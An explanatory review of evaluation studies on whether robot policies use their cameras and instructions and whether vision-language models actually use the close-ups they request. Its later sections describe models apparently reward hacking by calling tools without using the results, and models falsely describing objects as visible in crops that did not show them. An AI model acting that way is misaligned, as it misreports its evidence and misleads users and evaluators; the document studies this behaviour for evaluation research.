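Researchers still disagree about the diagnosis. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) cites earlier work that attributes the problem to covariate shift rather than causal confusion. In covariate shift, an agent's small errors lead it into situations that the demonstrations never covered. The paper considers the problem unsolved under either diagnosis. Apart from costly queries to an expert, it finds only remedies for particular cases, none of which has been shown to work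 in other cases.

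## Robot policies with the camera or the instruction removed

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Its inputs are usually a third-person camera image of the whole scene, a close-up from a camera on the robot's wrist, an instruction such as "put the bowl on the stove", and the joint state, a list of numbers for the position of the arm and gripper. The model computes a short series of movements, called an action chunk, and the robot carries out some or all of them before the model processes new inputs.

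Most tests of VLAs use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm handles household objects. It has four suites of ten tasks each. The tasks in Spatial differ in how the objects are arranged, those in Object differ in which object to pick up, and those in Long each take several steps. A scene in these three suites normally belongs to a single task, so a policy that recognizes the scene can identify the task without the instruction. The Goal suite uses one scene for all ten tasks, so the policy needs the instruction to determine, for example, whether the bowl goes on the stove or into the drawer.

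A policy without instructions can therefore only guess which task to do on Goal. If it picks one task per run and evaluators run all ten tasks equally often, it succeeds about 10% of the time, however skillful it is. On the other three suites it could in principle score 100%.

LIBERO's tests also closely resemble its training data. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that each test task has the same instruction, objects, surroundings and success criterion as a training task. Only the objects' starting positions differ, and the differences are hardly visible to people. A policy could score well by repeating a memorized movement with small corrections.

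### Runs without a camera or the joint state

*Let It Be Simple* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed one input at a time from a small VLA with about 109 million active parameters and ran it 500 times on each suite.

| Success (%) | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 96.4 | 99.6 | 96.8 | 85.2 |
| No wrist camera | 92.2 | 96.4 | 88.0 | 53.2 |
| No image | 82.2 | 96.0 | 85.4 | 31.8 |
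| No joint state | 33.8 | 18.2 | 44.0 | 2.0 |
| No instruction | 82.0 | 97.2 | 8.8 | 55.2 |

The "no image" row is hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues attribute the 96.0% on Object to information in the joint state and the task context, which suggests that the policy had no camera. But they list the wrist camera separately, so "no image" may mean only that the third-person view was missing. They also don't specify whether they trained a new policy for each row. Either way, the policy could do most of the short tasks without the third-person view, and needed it much more on Long.

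*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) blacked out the cameras of existing models. Success fell nearly to zero when every camera was black, but three models that also had a wrist camera still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of runs when only the third-person camera was black. Black frames are unlike anything in the training data, so these figures may exaggerate how much the models needed the missing view. The wrist camera also mattered in a gentler test, which changed the third-person camera's position and field of view. Success fell from 97.1% to 59.7% for OpenVLA-OFT, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and from 95.3% to 16.8% for a version without the wrist camera.

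In Chen and colleagues' table, removing the joint state hurts performance far more than removing an image. Yet the policy without joint state matched recorded demonstrations as accurately as the full policy did, so an open-loop test like those on nuScenes would have missed the problem. To locate the failure, Chen and colleagues took failed runs of the policy without joint state and restarted them from simulator states saved shortly before the grasp. The full policy completed 94.4% of these runs and the policy without joint state 5.6%, so the task could usually still be completed from those states. When they restarted from successful runs of the full policy instead, the policy without joint state completed only 38.9%.

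They tentatively suggest that the images already show where the arm is, but that explicit numbers are easier to learn from and more reliable once the arm leaves the demonstrated path. The effect is the reverse of the copycat problem, in which information about the robot's own motion makes a policy better at predicting the demonstrator's actions but worse at controlling the robot.

These experiments remove an input for the whole run, so they could miss a policy that uses its cameras at the start and then stops using them. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act Under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested for this by cutting the cameras off partway through. They used 18 kitchen tasks from another simulator, RoboCasa365, with 50 scenes each. They ran each policy with all its cameras, then repeated every successful run from the same starting state and with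 the same random seed, cutting the cameras off after 30%, 45% or 60% of the time the policy had originally taken.

| Successes kept (%), cameras lost at 30 / 45 / 60% of the run | pi-0.5 | GR00T N1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrist camera lost | 16.5 / 21.9 / 30.7 | 16.5 / 26.7 / 37.7 |
| Both third-person cameras lost | 34.0 / 36.5 / 47.6 | 24.7 / 28.5 / 40.7 |
| All cameras lost | 3.8 / 8.6 / 17.6 | 4.8 / 8.9 / 12.4 |

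The averages cover all 18 tasks and count a task as zero if the policy never solved it, which makes the figures for pi-0.5 somewhat too low. Even so, both models clearly kept using their cameras during the run. Removing the wrist camera hurt performance more than removing both other cameras.

Which cameras pi-0.5 needs most depends on the task. With all its cameras, it turned on a sink faucet in 30 scenes. It failed in all 30 when it lost the wrist camera at 30% of the run, and succeeded in all 30 when it lost the third-person cameras instead. In the scenes where it had closed a fridge with all its cameras, it still did so 70% of the time after losing the wrist camera, but only 9% of the time after losing the third-person cameras. When it lost all its cameras at 60% of the run, it still closed the fridge in 57% of the scenes it had solved before, presumably because it only had to keep pushing.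 Acting open-loop at the end of such a task is therefore not evidence of a bad policy.

Policies also act without new observations within each chunk of movements. On LIBERO-Long, Chen and colleagues' policy succeeded in 85.2% of runs when it carried out all ten movements before observing again, but in only 33.0% when it observed after every movement. More frequent observation is therefore not always better, even for a policy that needs its cameras. The policy generates a new plan from fresh random noise after each observation, so successive plans may have conflicted.

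### Reaching for the usual place

A policy can need an image without using the part that matters for the task. To test for this, Zhou and colleagues changed the objects in the scene. In one LIBERO task, the robot has to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and put it in a basket. When they replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, the policy picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle without replacing it, the gripper closed on air where the bottle usually stood.

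Picking up the soup is weak evidence that the policy ignores what it sees. The instruction was impossible to follow, and nothing in the training data had taught the policy to refuse, so it may have picked the object most like a bottle. Grasping at air is stronger evidence. The most informative test is to move the bottle, because then there is a correct action and it differs from the memorized one. Zhou and colleagues found that the arm went toward the old position. The success rates of OpenVLA and pi-0, an earlier version of pi-0.5, dropped to zero once the object had moved more than 0.2 simulator units, while pi-0.5's reached zero only after about 0.4 units. On the Goal suite with changed positions, pi-0.5 succeeded in 38% of runs and the other two in none.

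Other groups found the same weakness. A larger version of Chen and colleagues' policy scored between 95.6% and 100% on the ordinary suites. On the LIBERO-PRO variations, it averaged 75.5% when the objects looked different and 2.6% when they swapped places. Fei and colleagues found that adding distracting objects to the table barely affected five of their ten models, but moving the target affected them a great deal.

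Low success after an object is moved doesn't prove that the policy failed to detect the move. The policy may have detected the bottle in its new place but had too little training in reaching there. The direction of the reach distinguishes the two explanations. Zhou and colleagues show individual runs in which the arm heads for the old place, but they don't count how often this happens.

Other results also suggest that the policies replay familiar movements. When Fei and colleagues changed the arm's starting pose, pi-0's success rate fell from 94.2% to 6.6% and OpenVLA-OFT's from 97.1% to 37.2%. Zhou and colleagues tested a policy that could put a bowl on the stove or turn the stove on. When asked to do one and then the other, it failed and produced fragments of movements from its training.

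But black frames stopped nearly every run, so this can't be pure replay, which would need no camera. The results would make sense if these policies use the image to recognize the scene, start the movement that belongs to it, and make small corrections near the object. Such a policy would score high on image dependence by the formula given earlier, yet still miss a bottle on the other side of the table.

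### Training with masked cameras

If a policy fails when it loses a camera, its developers can train it with cameras missing. Jiang and colleagues trained their two models for another 30,000 steps, switching off the wrist camera, the third-person cameras or everything in 40% of the examples. The network could not attend to a missing view. During test runs, a second system filled in predicted images for as long as they seemed reliable. Jiang and colleagues call the combination MINT.

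Their overall score averages ordinary success with the nine retention figures. For GR00T N1.5, it rose from 0.246 to 0.462. A control model that received the same amount of extra training with all cameras working, and also used the predicted images, reached 0.351. So about half of the improvement came from masking during training, and the rest mainly from more training and the predicted images. The predicted images added only 0.024 to a model that had already trained with masking. For pi-0.5, the score rose from 0.257 to 0.349, but there was no such control.

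Success with all cameras working also rose, from 45.0% to 54.4% for GR00T N1.5. Jiang and colleagues suggest that masking may have made the model rely less on superficial cues. But the control model reached 53.2% without masking, so extra training accounts for nearly all of this gain.

Masked training deliberately makes a policy less dependent on any one camera, which changes the meaning of a blind score. After MINT, GR00T N1.5 kept 37% of its successes when it lost all its cameras 60% of the way through a run, compared with 12% before MINT. An auditor looking for policies that ignore their cameras might count the higher retention against the policy, while Jiang and colleagues count it as robustness. A policy that can cope without a camera and one that never used it both score well on retention. Moving an object while the cameras are working would distinguish them.

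### Instructions that the scene gives away

Much of LIBERO can be solved without reading the instructions. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu et al., 2026) trained a VLA on all four suites without any instructions. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng et al., 2026) ran three existing models with the instructions removed.

| Success (%) | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
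| Qwen3-VL-GR00T, with instructions | 97.8 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-GR00T, trained without them | 90.2 | 99.6 | 9.8 | 86.0 | 71.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, with instructions | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 | 97.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, run without them | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 | 69.1 |
| pi-0.5, with instructions | 98.8 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 92.4 | 96.9 |
| pi-0.5, run without them | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 | 51.7 |
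| pi-0, with instructions | 96.8 | 98.8 | 95.8 | 85.2 | 94.2 |
| pi-0, run without them | 28.0 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 15.6 | 18.5 |

The scores near 10% on Goal are what a competent policy would get by guessing which of the ten tasks to do, so retention there is about zero after subtracting chance. All four models must use the instruction on Goal, since they could not otherwise score above 95%.

Fei and colleagues ran a similar test and report that blank instructions significantly degraded OpenVLA-OFT only on Long. This is hard to reconcile with the 10.0% that Fang and colleagues measured on Goal, because the Goal scene doesn't indicate which task to do.

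Lian and colleagues explain the results with an inequality. Write $v$ for the images, $\ell$ for the instruction and $a$ for the action. The information that the instruction and the action share, once the images are known, cannot exceed the uncertainty about the instruction that the images leave:

$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v).$$

On Goal, ten equally likely tasks leave $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits of uncertainty about the task. When a scene always goes with the same task, that uncertainty is zero. The policy can then learn to predict every demonstrated movement from the images alone, and its training doesn't penalize it for ignoring the instruction.

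The inequality describes the data, but a particular model may still rely on a redundant instruction, so the two kinds of test can give different results. The policy that Lian and colleagues trained without instructions scored 99.6% on Object, so instructions have practically no value on that suite. Yet removing the instructions lowered Pi-0.5's score on the same suite from 98.2% to 56.6%, which shows that it depended on an input it could have learned to do without.

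Some of that drop may only be a reaction to a strange prompt, and pi-0's results make this likely. It scored 3.4% on Goal, well below the 10% it would have got by choosing a task at random and doing it properly, so the missing instruction must have disturbed its movements as well as its choice of task. The two studies also used different models, which makes the comparison imperfect. Chen and colleagues' small policy scored 97.2% on Object and 8.8% on Goal without instructions, which looks much like the retrained one.

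The shortcut also appears outside LIBERO. On 24 tasks from RoboCasa, an earlier version of the kitchen simulator that Jiang and colleagues used, Lian and colleagues' policy scored 44.7% when trained without instructions and 47.8% when trained with them. In a third experiment, they trained on real robot recordings and tested in SimplerEnv, a simulator with an unfamiliar look. On the recordings, the policy without instructions had a prediction error of 0.13, which they call comparable to the full model's 0.08. In the simulator, it almost never succeeded, while the full model succeeded in 55.2% of runs. As with the driving planners, the error on recordings was a poor predictor of how the policy would act.

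### Giving the robot a different instruction

When the scene already determines the task, the instruction is redundant, but the policy may still be following it. To find out whether it is, an evaluator has to test the policy on cases where the instruction and the scene conflict, because the policy could succeed either way when they agree.

Fang and colleagues did this with LIBERO-CF, a set of 50 new tasks in LIBERO's scenes. They kept each scene's layout but asked for something else that was possible there, such as picking up an object that had only been in the background during training. For each run, they recorded whether the robot followed the instruction or did what it had practiced in that scene.

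| Share of runs (%) | Did the instructed task | Did the practiced task |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| pi-0 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| pi-0.5 | 13.2 | 60.9 |

The robots had little or no practice at the new tasks, so a low score in the first column could reflect a lack of skill. The second column is better evidence because a robot that understood the instruction but lacked the skill would fumble with the right object, whereas these robots completed the wrong task. In another test, Fang and colleagues kept the new instruction but removed the object that the practiced task called for. Average success on the instructed task doubled from 20% to 40%, so the familiar object had been drawing the robots away from tasks they could do.

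The swaps also suggest that pi-0 relies less on language than its 18.5% average with blank instructions implies. On the Object scenes, when instructed to do a different task, it never completed that task but completed the practiced one in 45.0% of runs, compared with 26.8% when it had no instruction. Having a normal-looking sentence in the prompt seems to matter more than what the sentence means. Zhou and colleagues saw something similar when they replaced the instruction with "xxx" or random letters and the robot carried on with the salad dressing as usual.

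On a real robot, Fang and colleagues placed three identical cups in a row. They gave the pi-0.5 policy 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle cup and one each for the left and right cups. It took the middle cup in eight of ten trials when asked for the left one, and in seven of ten when asked for the right one. In a similar test with drinks cans, with 20 demonstrations for Coke and one each for Sprite and Fanta, it went for the correct can in 29 of 30 trials. The policy can evidently follow an instruction that names a distinctive object but fail to follow one that describes a position.

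In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested a robot policy in a scene where only the instruction identified the task, and it completed the instructed task in 97% of trials. In scenes where the layout also identified the task, they swapped the instruction for another one, and the same type of policy followed the new instruction in 0% of trials. A single policy trained on both kinds of scene followed the instruction in 98% of trials in the first kind and 0% in the second.

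The last result rules out the simplest explanation, that the network cannot interpret instructions or is generally too insensitive to them. The same network followed instructions almost perfectly where it had needed them in training and ignored them elsewhere. Removing the instruction would have shown this less clearly, because a policy that ignores a redundant instruction can still perform badly when given an empty prompt.

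How completely a policy ignores a redundant instruction depends on its training. On the same episodes, pi-0.5 obeyed the swapped instruction 28% of the time and completed neither task 42% of the time. Swapping the instruction disrupted many runs without getting the policy to do the new task, so an evaluator who measured only whether its behavior changed would have overestimated how well it follows instructions.

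Policies can also rely on language and ignore vision. Xie and Alanwar added a visual tag to the training images that identified the task in every frame. The policy never learned to use the tag, which they attribute to the instruction already explaining the demonstrations. They also tested six vision-language models, which answer questions and don't move a robot, and many answers copied the text when it contradicted the image. So neither input dominates in every case. In the robot experiments, when one input already accounted for the training data, training did little to make the policy use the other.

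### Remedies that raise the score and remedies that restore the instruction

Lian and colleagues propose a training method, LangForce, that rewards a policy for movements that reveal which instruction it received. The reward is

$$\log p(\ell \mid a, v) - \log p(\ell \mid v),$$

which measures how much easier it becomes to guess the instruction once the action is known as well as the scene. The network computes a prediction from the images alone and another from the images and the instruction, and training pushes the two apart.

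LangForce raised success from 55.2% to 66.5% on SimplerEnv, from 47.8% to 52.6% on RoboCasa and from 97.4% to 99.4% on LIBERO-Goal. Lian and colleagues take the improvement on Goal as confirmation that the method mitigates the shortcut, but a model that scores 97.4% there is already following its instructions. It might be ignoring them on the other three LIBERO suites, but ordinary tests on those suites can't reveal this, and Lian and colleagues report no tests with swapped instructions on LIBERO. On RoboCasa, some of the gain has little to do with language. In the six tasks where the robot puts something away and closes a door or drawer, LangForce scored 55.7% and the policy trained without instructions scored 54.0%, both above the ordinary model's 50.3%.

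They also measured how well each model could predict the instruction from the images on Goal. The average error per word fragment was 9.47 nats with LangForce and 8.51 without it (a nat is about 1.44 bits). They interpret the higher figure as healthy uncertainty about the task, but both models were very bad at predicting the text, and a larger error doesn't show that a model reads its instructions more carefully. Someone who knew the ten instructions and guessed among them would have an error of only $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ nats for the whole sentence.

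The reward also has a limit. If the scene fully determines the instruction, $p(\ell \mid v)$ is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The other term can't be greater than 0, so the policy has nothing to gain. The method can help where the scene leaves some doubt about the instruction, but it is weakest where the instruction is easiest to infer from the scene. The best evidence for it comes from a real robot that Lian and colleagues trained to pick up four kinds of vegetables. The robot succeeded in 97 of 120 trials with LangForce and 71 of 120 without it. These counts don't separate picking the wrong vegetable from dropping the right one.

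Fang and colleagues leave the trained model alone and change how it acts. Their method, counterfactual action guidance, computes one movement with the instruction, $a_{\text{cond}}$, and one without it, $a_{\text{uncond}}$, and exaggerates the difference:

$$a = a_{\text{uncond}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{cond}} - a_{\text{uncond}}).$$

With $\omega = 1$ this is the ordinary policy. Suppose the robot would move its gripper 10 centimeters left, toward the familiar object, without an instruction, and 6 centimeters left when told to pick up something on the right. With $\omega = 1.5$ it moves 4 centimeters left, and with $\omega = 3$ it moves 2 centimeters right. If the instruction doesn't change the movement, increasing $\omega$ has no effect.

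Fang and colleagues tested this remedy with swapped instructions. In the stronger version, a separately trained policy without instructions supplies $a_{\text{uncond}}$. With this version, Pi-0.5 did the instructed task in 21.7% of runs, up from 13.2%, and the practiced task in 36.2%, down from 60.9%. The instruction had more influence, but the increase in correct tasks was only about a third of the decrease in wrong ones. For OpenVLA-OFT, wrong tasks fell from 78.6% to 41.0%, while correct ones rose only from 0.4% to 2.1%. Runs that completed neither task made up nearly all of the difference. These may be safer than runs that complete the wrong task, but they still don't follow the instruction.

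Removing the instruction from random training examples, the counterpart of masking cameras, made pi-0.5 follow instructions less often. Even with the guidance formula, it did the instructed task in only 3.7% of runs on the new Spatial tasks, compared with 24.4% for the unmodified model, and it did the practiced task in 86.5%, compared with 56.9%. Masked training teaches a policy to manage without an input, which is useful for a camera that might fail but harmful for an instruction that the scene already makes redundant.

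The most direct remedy is to collect demonstrations of several tasks in the same scene, as Lian and colleagues recommend, and surprisingly few are needed. Fang and colleagues tested pi-0.5 on four alternative tasks with a real robot. When it had seen only the main task in that scene, it succeeded in 3 of 40 trials. With 20 demonstrations of the main task and one of each alternative, it succeeded in 8, and with two of each alternative, in 22. Adding the guidance formula in the two-demonstration case raised successes to 30. But Xie and Alanwar's policy followed instructions in one kind of scene and ignored them in the other, which suggests that instruction-following learned in one scene may not carry over to the next. Developers may have to provide alternative tasks in every scene where they want the robot to follow instructions.

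## Visual tools whose returned images are replaced

Some vision-language models can zoom into a picture while they reason. The model receives a photograph and a question, reasons briefly, and calls a crop tool with the coordinates of a region. The tool returns an enlarged view, and the model reasons further, crops again or answers. Close-ups help because models usually process large photographs at reduced resolution, which can make a distant sign unreadable. But the close-up repeats part of a picture the model already has, so, like the robots whose scene revealed the task, the model may not need it.

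A tool call in the log shows only that the model asked for a close-up. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) describe a test in which a model called DeepEyes had to identify the material of a glove. Before zooming, it reasoned that food workers' gloves are commonly rubber. The researchers then returned an image of random colored pixels instead of the close-up. DeepEyes replied that the glove was indeed blue and smooth, and answered "rubber".

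Wang and colleagues describe the process as a causal diagram with four parts: the question with its image, the tool action, the returned crop and the answer. The question and image can affect the answer directly, through the crop, or through the tool action alone, for example if asking for a close-up makes the model more confident in what it already believed. Only the route through the crop uses the evidence the tool returned. To separate these routes, the researchers turned the tools off, then replaced every crop, then replaced one crop at a time.

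### Tools off and every crop replaced

They tested six open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The clearest results come from V*, a benchmark of 191 multiple-choice questions about small objects in large photographs. To turn the tools off, they gave the same model a prompt that didn't mention tools. To replace the crops, they returned a crop of the same size as the one the model requested, but from a random place in the same photograph. The model still had the full photograph and could respond to a wrong crop by asking for another.

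| Accuracy on V* (%) | Tools off | Real crops | Random crops | Random crops, forced answer | Runs reaching the call limit with random crops (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | not tested | 0 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 | not tested | 0 |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 | not tested | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 69.6 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | 73.0 | 59.2 |
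| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 36.6 | 84.8 |

Tools raised accuracy on V* by at most 6.9 points and made no difference to DeepEyes. Replacing DeepEyes's close-ups with random crops didn't lower its accuracy either. Since it requested one close-up per question on average, this is good evidence that it made little use of them. Thyme's stable score is much less informative because Thyme made only about one call for every ten questions, so few images could be replaced.

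Mini-o3's accuracy fell from 87.8% to 23.6% when the returned crops were replaced, but this drop exaggerates how much its answers depend on the crops. Mini-o3 often wrote in its reasoning that a crop didn't show what it had requested, then requested another, which was also wrong. The average number of calls rose from 2.1 to 9.1 per question, and 84.8% of runs reached the limit of 12. Runs that kept calling tools without giving an answer counted as wrong, which accounts for part of the drop.

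Wang and colleagues therefore added a forced-answer control. When a run reached the limit, they told the model that it could use no more tools and had to answer immediately, with all the wrong crops still in its context. This recovered 70% of the fall for Qwen3-VL-8B and 65% for Qwen3-VL-4B, but only 20% for Mini-o3.

They attribute the remaining drop partly to the loss of useful visual evidence, but the tools-off scores suggest that this is the smaller part. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 84.2% with no tools and 73.0% with random crops and a forced answer. About 11 points of its remaining 18.1-point drop therefore come from the wrong crops and the long search, rather than from losing what the real crops add. For Mini-o3, the same calculation gives about 46 of 51 points. The split is approximate because the two conditions used different prompts. In the terms introduced earlier, the crops have little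 value on V*, but these models' dependence on them is high.

Mini-o3 and the Qwen models made extra calls when their crops were replaced, which is better evidence than accuracy that they use the crops. A model that ignored its crops could not respond to one that showed the wrong place. DeepEyes made the same number of calls whatever the tool returned.

Scores also depend on the replacement image. With black crops, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 61.8%, twice its score with random ones. In one example, it treated the black image as a technical fault and answered from the original photograph. Mini-o3 scored 13.6% with black crops, even lower than with random ones.

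### One crop replaced at a time

Replacing every crop changes what the model does next, so its later reasoning and requests differ as well. To isolate a single crop, Wang and colleagues froze a run at one tool call. They kept the text, the earlier crops and the call itself, and varied only the image that came back. Then they added the marker that introduces an answer and read off the probability of each option. The gap $g$ is the probability of the correct option minus that of the strongest wrong one:

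$$g = p(\text{correct}) - p(\text{strongest wrong option}).$$

For call $i$, let $g_{i-1}$ be the gap before the call, $g_i^{\text{real}}$ the gap after the real crop, and $g_i^{\text{cf}}$ the gap after a random (counterfactual) one. The Visual Evidence Gain is the change due to the real crop minus the change due to the random crop:

$$\text{VEG}_i = (g_i^{\text{real}} - g_{i-1}) - (g_i^{\text{cf}} - g_{i-1}).$$

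Suppose that before the call, a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.45 and the strongest wrong option 0.35, a gap of 0.10. With the real crop, the probabilities become 0.80 and 0.10, a gap of 0.70. With a random crop, they become 0.60 and 0.25, a gap of 0.35. The real crop widened the gap by 0.60 and the random crop by 0.25, so the Visual Evidence Gain is 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35. The subtraction removes any effect of making the call itself, since the model made the same call in both cases.

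| Average change in the gap on V* | After the real crop | After a random crop | Visual Evidence Gain | Calls with a gain within 0.01 of zero (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.412 | 0.359 | 0.053 | 81 |
| Mini-o3 | 0.113 | 0.051 | 0.063 | 29 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.198 | 56 |

DeepEyes kept 87% of its improvement when random crops from elsewhere replaced its own. A simple before-and-after comparison would have missed this and ranked DeepEyes as the model that benefited most from its crops. Some random crops may have contained the object by chance, which would make the benefit of the model's own crops look smaller than it is, but this applies to all three models.

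The gain can also be negative. It averaged −0.20 in runs that Qwen3-VL-8B got wrong, so on average the crops it chose left it further from the correct answer than random crops would have. Mini-o3's crops became less useful as a run went on, with the average gain falling from 0.104 for the first call to 0.011 from the fourth onward.

### Calling without looking

Wang and colleagues then sorted every run into one of four groups. In "no call" runs, the model never used the tool. In "calling without looking" runs, either the gap was already above 0.95 before the first call or no crop had a gain of at least 0.01. "Looking without planning" covers the remaining runs in which the model either kept cropping after the gap had passed 0.95 or reached the call limit. They call the rest "calibrated".

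| Share of runs on V* (%) | DeepEyes | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Mini-o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No call | 19.4 | 13.1 | 5.2 | 10.5 |
| Calling without looking | 72.8 | 58.6 | 70.7 | 34.6 |
| Looking without planning | 0.0 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 9.9 |
| Calibrated | 7.9 | 24.1 | 20.9 | 45.0 |

The "calling without looking" group combines two kinds of behavior. In about 125 of Qwen3-VL-8B's 135 runs in this group, but only about 56 of DeepEyes's 139, the model already strongly favored the correct answer before its first call. A crop could hardly improve on that, though a person who is nearly sure may still reasonably check. In the remaining DeepEyes runs, roughly 83, there was room for improvement but the crops didn't help.

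A random crop also cannot show whether a confident model would change its answer, because the crop usually contains nothing that contradicts that answer. If the model is confident that a glove is blue, the evaluator would have to return a close-up of the same glove in red. The rule also mislabels runs in which every crop had a large negative gain as "calling without looking", although the crops clearly affected the model.

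Wang and colleagues report that most of the accuracy gained from tools comes from the calibrated runs. For Qwen3-VL-8B, these runs contribute 7.6 points, more than the overall gain of 6.9, because the other groups lose a little. Gains in the calibrated runs are to be expected, because the gap is measured using the correct answer. A calibrated run is by definition one in which the model was unsure and a crop moved it toward the correct option.

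### Questions that need a close-up

Whether a model relies on its crops also depends on the questions. For *VisualNeedle*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 questions about tiny details in crowded scenes such as shop fronts, bookcases and maps. In 99% of them, the relevant object fills at most 1% of the picture. They tested nine models, most of them much larger than those in the causal audit. None scored above 18% with the tools off, or above 10% from the question alone. With real crops, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 56.0%, compared with 63.0% for the majority vote of three people.

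They then replaced the crops, and for two of the models they tried several kinds of replacement.

| Accuracy on VisualNeedle (%) | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tools off | 14.3 | 16.3 |
| Real crops | 31.2 | 56.0 |
| Black crops | 8.3 | 12.0 |
| Blurred crops | 11.3 | 14.0 |
| Coarsely pixelated crops | 12.7 | 17.3 |
| Random crops | 23.7 | 25.7 |
| Random crops that exclude the object | 10.3 | 13.3 |

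Both models clearly used what the tool returned. Blurred and pixelated crops keep the region's rough colors and layout, but they removed nearly all the benefit, so the benefit came mainly from fine detail. Small differences among the lower scores mean little, because each replacement was run only once and a three-point difference is only nine questions.

The last two rows show a weakness of random crops as a control. Accuracy with random crops was still higher than with no tools, but only because some crops happened to contain the object. When Chen and colleagues excluded the object from the crops, accuracy fell by another 12 or 13 points. GPT-5.4 makes about 11 calls per question with real crops, and a model that makes so many calls has many chances to get a random crop containing the object.

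On V*, the same nine models still scored between 75.9% and 87.4% with black crops. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 97.4% to 84.3%. V* questions seldom require the crops, so an evaluator who tested Gemini 3.1 Pro only on V* might have wrongly concluded that it makes little use of them.

An agent can use a crop without using it well. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both obtained a crop containing the whole object in about 77% of runs, but GPT-5.4's accuracy was 25 points lower. After the object first appeared in a crop, GPT-5.4 made almost ten more crops on average, and Gemini made about two. Some of the crops counted as containing the object may have been too large to make it readable, because a crop could cover a quarter of the picture and still count.

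### The share of errors that a good crop corrects

These tests let each model decide when and where to crop, which makes it hard to compare a model that rarely crops with one that never stops. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reframe*, avoided this by inserting the same crop request into every model's run. They returned a close-up of the correct region, a random region or a plain gray image, and told the model to answer without further calls. The original photograph remained visible throughout. They summarize the results on V* as

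$$\text{observation dependence} = 100 \times \frac{S_{\text{correct}} - S_{\text{bad}}}{100 - S_{\text{bad}}},$$

where $S_{\text{correct}}$ is the accuracy with the correct crop and $S_{\text{bad}}$ the average accuracy with the random and gray ones. The formula has the same form as the earlier correction for guessing, with the bad-crop score in the place of chance. It gives the share of errors under bad crops that disappear when the model gets the correct one.

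The paper's own model, also called Reframe, scored 96.9% with the correct crop and 87.2% on average with the bad ones. The correct crop removed 9.7 of the 12.8 points of error the model had with bad crops, which gives a dependence of 75.5. Dependence was 19.5 for DeepEyes, 23.3 for Pixel Reasoner, 34.2 for Thyme and 41.9 for DeepEyesV2, a successor to DeepEyes.

Because the score is a share of errors, it mixes a model's use of the crop with its general accuracy. DeepEyesV2 improved by 10.2 points when given the correct crop instead of bad ones, slightly more than Reframe did. Its dependence score is much lower because it made twice as many errors as Reframe with bad crops, and the correct crop fixed fewer than half of them. A model that got every question right with the correct crop would score 100, even if it had missed only one question with the bad crops. The score for an accurate model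 also depends on very few questions. If Reframe had missed one more question with the correct crop, its score would have dropped by about four points.

### Rewarding only the final answer

In *CodeV*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) first checked whether the crops were relevant. Among DeepEyes's correct answers on V*, only 57% came with at least one crop that contained an object the question asked about. For Pixel Reasoner, it was 43%. They suspect that models learn to request images and then ignore them because of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn its reward without doing what the developers intended.

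These models are trained partly by reinforcement learning, in which they attempt each question several times and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. If the reward depends on the final answer, perhaps with a bonus for using the tool, then an attempt that examined the crop gets no more reward than one that ignored it. Wang and colleagues propose the same explanation and extend it to wasted calls, which don't lower the reward if the answer is right. They present it as a hypothesis, because testing it would require training runs that differ only in the reward. They suggest outcome-only rewards as a factor common to their models, but this doesn't explain why Mini-o3 reacts strongly to a wrong crop and DeepEyes hardly at all.

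*Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts more of the blame on training questions that the model can answer from the full photograph, because they give it no reason to read the crop. The researchers retrained DeepEyes with its published method and tested it during training. Its accuracy on V* with the tools off rose from 71.9% to 83.3%. They also tested it with its first crop replaced by one that did not contain the object. The share of replies that described the object as visible anyway rose from 51.7% to 100% over the same training run. The two trends fit the explanation but don't prove that one caused the other.

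The released version of DeepEyes stated or implied an answer before its first crop on 88.0% of questions, and kept that answer in 95.2% of those cases.

Hou and colleagues' remedy was to reward the crops as well as the answer. While their model, CodeV, was being trained, a second model judged whether each crop helped to answer the question. They report that this greatly increased the share of correct answers that came with a relevant crop. But CodeV can earn the crop reward by obtaining a relevant crop, even if it misreads it. When Zhao and colleagues gave CodeV a crop centered on the object, it denied in 87.9% of cases that the object was there.

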